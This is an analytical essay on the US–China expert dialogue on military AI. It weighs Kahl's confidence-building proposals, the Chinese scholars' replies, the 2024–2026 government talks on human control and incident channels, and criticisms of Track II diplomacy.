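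Kahl cites past research on arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military uses are harder to tell from its civilian ones, and they see more unrelated secrets when a country uses the technology more widely. Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, which made treaties on them easier to verify. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies like drones and cyberweapons, which are hard to recognise and have many uses.

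An inspector who wanted to confirm that a drone waits for a person's permission to fire would probably have to examine its targeting software. The inspector would also learn what the drone can recognise, and therefore how to hide from it or fool it. Kahl fears that such risks could keep one or both countries out of an agreement.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a vicious circle in verifying limits on the training of advanced AI models. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access. Better monitoring technology may not solve this problem, because AI that is better at finding violations is also better at working out secrets from innocent-looking records.

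Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive checks.

Kahl does not rule out cooperation, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. That precedent shows that bitter rivals can make agreements, but it is less encouraging for AI because the missiles in those treaties were among the easiest weapons to verify.

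### Kahl's eight proposals

Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking even if nothing more ambitious follows. The eight measures on the list require quite different things from the other side.

Two of the proposals require only agreement on terms. The countries would draw up a common classification of failures and incidents, sorted by Sisson's three methods, and define the four kinds of dangerous use. Neither step would reveal secrets, and experts could draft both. The work would probably be slow, though, since the teams never published a common definition of an autonomous weapon. The line between "intentional" and "unauthorized" use would be particularly hard to draw, because a government that had ordered the use could falsely claim that an officer had disobeyed orders.

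Another two proposals call for sharing information. The armed forces would exchange their principles for testing AI and describe their testing processes, but would not share code. They would also notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems, such as drone swarms, and report afterwards on the safety lessons. Neither side could easily tell whether the other follows the testing procedures it describes. Exercises are easier to observe, but an observer cannot see which drones use AI. Once nearly every military system uses AI, nearly every exercise would require notification, so the rule would need a clearer trigger, such as the number of uncrewed aircraft flying together.

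Two more proposals aim to improve communication. One is a standard procedure for contacting the other side when an AI-enabled system does something its owner did not intend. The other would protect official channels, including crisis lines, from synthetic media (text, audio or video made by AI). Both governments would promise not to use AI to fake or manipulate communications, and would agree on ways to verify a message or voice. In the drone incident, the owner could call to explain the jamming, and a prearranged code would help show that the caller's voice was not cloned. Each side can test this protection for itself, but it does not help if nobody answers the call.

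The remaining two proposals would limit how each country uses AI. In peacetime encounters, such as fighter jets intercepting a patrol aircraft or one ship shadowing another, both countries would require a person to authorise any use of weapons. They would also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which they direct their nuclear forces. This promise would add to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

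Nobody outside a ship or command centre can see whether a person approved a shot. The pledge would still give each military a reason to design its systems and train its crews to require that approval, and it would restrict them little because it does not apply in wartime. But it might not have prevented the drone incident, because the drone jammed a radar and fired nothing, and Kahl does not say whether jamming counts as "weapons employment".

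The NC3 pledge covers interference by AI but not by human hackers or missiles. This is an odd gap, because the cause would matter little to a president whose nuclear communications had just failed. Speed is probably the best argument for singling out AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

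### The Chinese replies

Sun likes Sisson's model but thinks it includes too little technical detail and politics. Sun prefers a hybrid approach to ranking, in which governments start with systems close to deployment while watching for immature technologies that suddenly catch up. In the invented table, they would deal with the drone first but monitor the cyberweapon. This is probably the most practical answer in the exchange, since it does not depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate.

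Sun also proposes detailed error logs. For errors that people cannot explain, regular reports would record when a system's decisions differed sharply from what its operators expected, such as a missile defence system failing to recognise an incoming threat. Over time, these reports could show whether the model or something outside it was at fault. Sun does not say who would read the logs. Armed forces would presumably not share a record of the threats their missile defence systems had missed, because it would be very useful to an enemy.

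Engineers distinguish systems in which a person approves each action ("in the loop"), systems that a person supervises and can stop ("on the loop"), and systems that run without either ("out of the loop"). Sun would insist on a person in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but thinks some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually do without constant control if people could trace afterwards what the systems had done. The drone incident is a problem for this division, because a reconnaissance drone that fires nothing can still start a crisis.

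Sun thinks human control must be demonstrable wherever it is necessary, because the human role in many systems amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". This goes further than the Chinese glossary, which requires only confirmation at critical points. To demonstrate control, an armed force might have to show how long its operators take to decide and how often they refuse approval. Those figures would also reveal how fast it can fight, which would raise a version of Kahl's problem.

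On politics, Sun wants the major powers to agree on "red lines", military uses of AI that would be strictly off limits, but does not specify any. Sun also suggests advance notice of deployments, joint crisis simulations and reports after operations, with binding international rules as a later goal.

Xiao thinks the obstacle has a deeper cause, which the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. States that arm only to protect themselves all end up less secure, which is the logic of the arms race that Meserole feared. Xiao sees this pattern in AI, where no binding treaty exists and China regards American export controls and investment restrictions as an attempt to hold it back. Xiao's examples are rather one-sided, since they include many American restrictions but no Chinese military AI programme that might worry Washington.

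Xiao writes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward" and that both countries should stop treating AI as a zero-sum struggle, keep official channels open in a crisis and work together on AI safety. Xiao also calls for red lines, but uses the term quite differently from a colleague at the same institute writing in the same publication. Xiao's red lines are sensitive subjects on which cooperation is not feasible, and Xiao wants governments to mark them out clearly and stop adding to them.

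Trust probably can't come first, because governments mostly judge each other by what they do. They usually begin with small steps that do little harm if the other side cheats. Xiao partly accepts this, calling for incremental measures and describing a joint ranking of risks as a constructive starting point.

In the closing comment, Sisson agrees that the model leaves out technical detail and the political setting, but says this was deliberate. Sisson thinks discussions of military AI tend to be either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to be useful. The model is meant to give people from both countries something to work with "when the time is right", not to predict anything. This is a fair defence of a simple model, but it does not explain how the two sides would choose between the rankings.

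### The June 2026 report from CISS

CISS researchers and other Chinese experts took up several of these proposals in the report that Xiao and colleagues published in June 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks.

Sun's chapter, which first appeared in May as *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), deals with the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both countries should consider the possible benefits of using it there. Sun proposes that they instead examine nuclear systems step by step, identify the risks at each step and agree where AI must not be used. They might, for instance, let AI sort satellite images but not recommend a launch.

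This does not conflict with Kahl's pledge, because Sun is discussing the AI that a country puts into its own nuclear systems, while Kahl wants to stop countries from using AI against each other's nuclear systems.

Sun also suggests that Britain, France and Russia could adopt the principle, and that it could cover other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential". Sun does not say which systems these are, but suggests that Track II talks could start on the definition.

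Sun advises the governments to build on principles they already share instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". This advice is more cautious than Sun's 2025 essay, which proposed advance notices and joint simulations.

Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, examines the risks at three levels in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), which also became a chapter of the report. At the tactical level, both armed forces already use AI widely in weapons and support systems. It speeds up intelligence work and strikes. Each use is fairly limited, but an accident can still spread. At the operational level, AI combines information from many sources to advise commanders, who may trust it too much. An isolated incident could then become a confrontation before anyone understands it.

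Qi worries most about the strategic level. If AI helps one country find a weaker country's nuclear forces, the weaker country may fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. Leaders could also act on faked information or on advice from systems with biased data. Qi argues that the problem is much wider than who controls the launch button, because AI is present at many points in the process that leads to a decision. A president might personally decide whether to launch but rely on a warning that AI had filtered and ranked. This is a good reason for Sun's step-by-step approach, since the principle of human control guarantees little by itself.

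Qi's most practical proposal is a communication channel that officials would use only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether it is local or spreading, and whether somebody has faked it. They would not use it to argue about blame. A short template would cover when the incident happened, what it affected, how confident each side is about who caused it, any signs of faking, and the steps taken to contain it. After the drone incident, a first message could state that one drone had jammed a radar for four minutes, that its owner suspected a misread signal, and that similar drones were returning to base. The template gives Kahl's "standardized communication procedures" some specific content, though the destroyer's government would still have to decide whether to believe the message.

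Dong Ting's chapter in the same report deals with fake videos and other synthetic content that reaches the public during a crisis. Dong wants the governments to use the official channels, which Kahl wants to protect, to gain a few hours for checking such content before they respond politically. The model is the Washington–Moscow hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong also wants compatible labels that show where an image came from. Dong concedes that a leader can hardly ask an angry public to wait, though the first proposal more or less requires this.

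### Where the experts agree and where they part

The experts disagree more about what to do first than about the dangers. None of them proposes keeping AI out of the armed forces, and Kahl, Sun, Xiao and Qi all treat human control of nuclear weapons as a basis for further steps. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also suggests that agreements on AI may be easier to reach in the nuclear field than elsewhere.

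Kahl and Xiao disagree most clearly over how much of the wider US–China relationship has to change. Armed forces could carry out most of Kahl's list without settling any other dispute, and the list does not mention export controls. Xiao treats those controls as part of the same problem. If Beijing takes Xiao's view, an agreement to give notice of drone exercises could have to wait for a compromise on computer chips.

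The Chinese proposals also put more weight on international rules. Sun and Qi both want the two countries to work through the United Nations, while Kahl's proposals are all bilateral. The CISS version of Qi's chapter also calls for pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. China has had such a policy since 1964 and the United States has always declined to adopt one, so this would require a much larger change from Washington. Neither government has lately shown much enthusiasm for multilateral efforts. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz describes both as less engaged at a recent summit on military AI.

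But experts from the same country also disagree. Qi doubts that the rivalry is simply a security dilemma, because each side wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. If so, Xiao's remedy is not enough, since two governments could understand each other's intentions perfectly and still have good reason to worry. Qi is also more open than Sun to sharing some testing practices, but says only that this could "perhaps" happen in the future.

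The ideas with the broadest support, a channel for incidents and a promise to keep people in charge, are also the ones that reveal the least. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement sounds broader than Kahl's pledge on peacetime encounters but is much vaguer, and Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

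## What the dialogue achieved and the case against it

Both chairs wanted governments to take over from the experts. Shortly before the first official talks, Brookings said the teams had kept their work discreet partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The official talks are therefore one test of the dialogue, but a rough one, because governments start and stop talking for many reasons unrelated to experts.

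### The official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

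The two governments also sent different kinds of officials. The department for North America at China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, while Washington saw them as a way to manage specific risks. Geopolitechs still thought a calm conversation was a meaningful step. Ryan Hass was harsher in the Brookings Institution podcast, calling the Biden administration's one attempt at talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results.

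In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks and concentrated on chips, as Geopolitechs recounts. That changed in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue. Trump told Fox News afterwards that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive, and wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The experts had discussed the same danger in Munich three months earlier.

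The talks moved faster in the autumn. On 24 September, Phoenix News (2026), a Chinese outlet, reported a commerce ministry statement that the two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI for the first time. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and set up a regular dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

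The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. After the experts had spent three years comparing definitions, their governments still did not consistently use the same name for the technology.

The governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. The same Chinese spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

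In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent returned with the agreement on military AI.

Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent describing that agreement in two ways. One is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a patrol drone that decides to jam a ship's radar, but the second would change almost nothing, because it is hard to imagine any armed force starting a major operation without people. Both versions come from the American side. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges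 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi made a more general call in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control.

### What the participants say they achieved

Participants make three main claims: that the dialogue continued when relations were bad, that it reduced misunderstandings, and that its experts agreed on human control of nuclear weapons before the presidents did.

The first claim is easy to confirm. The dialogue began in Trump's first term, continued under Biden and was still running in Trump's second. Edelman thinks it lasted because it rested on "mutual interest" and did not require the governments to trust each other. But survival is a modest achievement for privately funded talks, which can continue as long as two institutes and a donor want them to. It is more impressive compared with the official talks, which the Biden administration managed to hold only once.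 When the governments resumed talks in 2026, each country had a group of experts who had discussed the subject with the other side for years.

The second claim is harder to judge. Brookings wrote that the dialogue had shown experts could "narrow differences and puncture myths" about how each side uses AI, but did not name any of the myths. Chris Meserole's account of the early memos on AI failures is the best example and a good one, but Meserole helped start the project. Neither institute offers stronger evidence, such as a record of what participants believed before and after the talks, or an official's description of a decision the talks changed.

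Xiao Qian was more reserved at the Brookings Institution webinar. Xiao believed that the dialogue had met its original objectives and built understanding and trust among the experts, but admitted that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". In particular, falling trust and competition over technology had made it less certain that the countries could establish confidence-building measures.

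This admission deserves some weight because Xiao's institute hosts the dialogue and benefits if people think it succeeded. It also makes the success sound smaller, because Xiao describes trust among a few dozen people, while the organisers wanted to reduce misunderstandings between two countries.

### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement?

Colin Kahl told the webinar audience that human control of nuclear launch decisions was among the points the experts had agreed on, and that he was "proud to say" Biden and Xi had since endorsed it. Kahl implied that the dialogue deserved some credit but stopped short of claiming that it caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the work, did claim that, saying the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary".

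The experts reached the principle before the presidents endorsed it. At least six months before the Lima meeting, Brookings reported that both teams believed humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

But the US government had adopted a similar principle even earlier. In its Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that Washington would welcome the same from China and Russia.

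Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when the review came out, and his office oversaw it. So the principle may have passed from the US government to the dialogue, rather than the reverse. The experts may instead have reached it independently, since their earliest scenarios included nuclear use, though the points they affirmed in 2020 did not.

If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, because US officials did not need persuading. The official observers or the military professors on the Chinese team could have told Chinese leaders that China would give up little by accepting the principle. The American experts could also have told US officials that China was likely to accept it, which is useful to know before a president raises an issue at a summit.

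However, American officials could also ask China directly, and Dean did so in public. The experts agreed before the presidents did, but this doesn't show whether the dialogue or ordinary diplomacy persuaded Beijing, because the order would have been the same either way.

The wording is a slightly better clue:

| Text | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision |
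| The experts, as Brookings reported in 2024 | The final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Suppose an AI system sorts radar data and sends a president a warning of incoming missiles. American policy would require a human to be involved in producing that warning, because it is critical to informing the president's decision. The other two texts would require only that the president make the decision. The presidents' statement is therefore closer to the experts' version than to existing American policy.

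This is weak evidence that the negotiators borrowed from the experts. A narrow promise is easier to agree on than a broad one, so negotiators who had never heard of the dialogue could easily have written the same short sentence.

Forrest's version is the least convincing. The experts' nuclear principle appeared before either glossary, and the glossaries define meaningful human control differently, so the presidents' agreement cannot have rested on a shared definition. An account from someone who negotiated the statement would be much better evidence, but neither Kahl nor Forrest cited one.

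The same caution applies to the incident channel of September 2026. It resembles what Kahl and Qi Haotian had proposed, but sudden worry about AI incidents could also have led the two governments to set it up without an expert's suggestion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern had grown in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, in April. Bessent also cited Mythos in May when discussing the planned talks.

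### The objection that unofficial talks change nothing

In the podcast, Hass said that people inside and outside government were sceptical of Track II dialogues in general. He named no critics of the Brookings–CISS talks.

Edelman's main answer is that such talks are deniable. Edelman also said that the format could never have more access than official talks but might produce better ideas, and compared it to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments could adopt or ignore. The comparison is somewhat generous to Track II, because governments choose the members of the UN group.

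Deniability also makes the dialogue harder to defend. If a government can use an idea and deny where it came from, outsiders will rarely be able to show that the dialogue had any influence, even if it did.

The official talks in Geneva fit this defence poorly. The experts had held nine rounds by then, and Brookings had just written that the official and unofficial talks could inform one another. Yet according to Hass, who runs the project, the officials came badly prepared. The dialogue's defenders can fairly reply that experts have no power to set an official agenda, but if so, even a very good unofficial dialogue may do little for the official one.

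Lu Chuanying gave a more specific reason for doubt at the webinar. Governments had spent a lot of time on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, Lu said, but without technology to verify compliance they ended up accusing each other of violations. Lu thought AI governance had started better because it focused more on technical safety, where both sides want the same thing.

Two governments can sincerely agree on a principle and still gain little from it. The statements on human control are as hard to verify as the cyber norms, so they could have the same result.

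Leaders may also refuse to accept limits during a race, as Trump's remark about guardrails suggests. Bessent answered after Shenzhen that requiring a human to be involved in major operations has nothing to do with competition. This seems right for nuclear launches, where the harm from a mistake far outweighs the benefit of a faster machine decision. It is less convincing for drones or air defence, where waiting for a person could lose a battle.

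### The objection that it lends legitimacy to the Chinese state

Another objection is that American institutions improve the reputation of the Chinese state when they treat its institutes as ordinary partners. CISS belongs to a state university, and a former vice foreign minister chaired it. The Chinese government censors the internet and uses AI to watch its own citizens, so a joint project on the responsible use of AI could make the government look better than it deserves.

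Critics usually make this argument about exchanges with China in general. In *Spies and Lies* (2022), for example, the researcher Alex Joske argued that Chinese intelligence officers had used think tanks and cultural groups as cover to convince influential foreigners that China's rise would be peaceful. His main example of such a think tank is the China Reform Forum, not CISS, and it would be unfair to treat CISS as a front because another institute was one.

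The milder version of the objection does apply. China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the 2025 webinar under a headline about "human-centered AI use". The main subjects CISS has announced for the rounds include drones, disinformation and loss of control, but not surveillance or censorship inside China. A reader who knew only this coverage would get a rather flattering picture of how China uses AI.

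The best reply is that the Chinese team's ties to the state are a large part of why the talks are worth holding. Chinese scholars with no access to officials might speak more freely, but they could not tell Americans much about how the Chinese armed forces think, or carry a warning back to them. Talking to people about avoiding war also does not imply approval of their government. Edelman pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to discuss security during the Cold War.

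I think the reply succeeds for the private meetings, which give the Chinese government little publicity, but it is weaker for webinars and joint publications. In those, the American participants could reduce the harm by talking openly about surveillance, much as American officials raised the misuse of AI in Geneva.

### The objection that information flows one way

Schneider said of this dialogue that the United States has been more open than China about its military AI policies, but did not present the imbalance as a reason to stop the talks. A critic could go further and argue that China learns more from the talks than the United States does.

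The published policies are poor evidence for this, because Chinese officers can read a Pentagon directive whether or not the dialogue continues. If anything, the imbalance gives Americans a stronger reason to attend, because private conversation is one of the few ways to learn what Chinese experts think about policies their government has not published.

Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, made a similar case for the official talks. Chow quotes her as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She added that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

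This is a good answer to Americans who fear giving too much away. It is less reassuring about a dialogue meant to build trust, because a Chinese official could justify attending in the same way.

The memos on how AI systems fail are harder to judge than the published policies. An engineer can use a description of a failure to make a system safer, to make a weapon more effective, or to attack someone else's system. The American team presumably judged the gain in safety worth this risk, but the memos are private, so outsiders cannot check.

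The membership of the Chinese team makes the question more sensitive. Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin work at the National University of Defense Technology, which the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2015. American exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list. The department said the university had used American components to build supercomputers, which the department believed supported work on nuclear explosives.

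The listing restricts exports but does not forbid conversation. An American can discuss published research or the laws of war with a professor from the university, but would generally need a licence to hand over controlled technical data. The presence of military scholars is a reason for the American side to be careful about what it shares, but it is not evidence that any participant revealed something they should have kept secret.

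Both the Chinese and American teams have military ties, and talks about military AI would be much less useful if none of the participants knew how armed forces work.

Members of Congress have worried more about joint research. In September 2024, House Republicans published *CCP on the Quad*, a report arguing that American universities' partnerships with Chinese ones had helped China develop military technology. A joint institute of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua was one of its main examples. That concern is easier to justify than the one about the dialogue, because engineers share more practical skills by working together in a laboratory than people do in a two-day discussion of a hypothetical drone accident, where they mostly exchange opinions.
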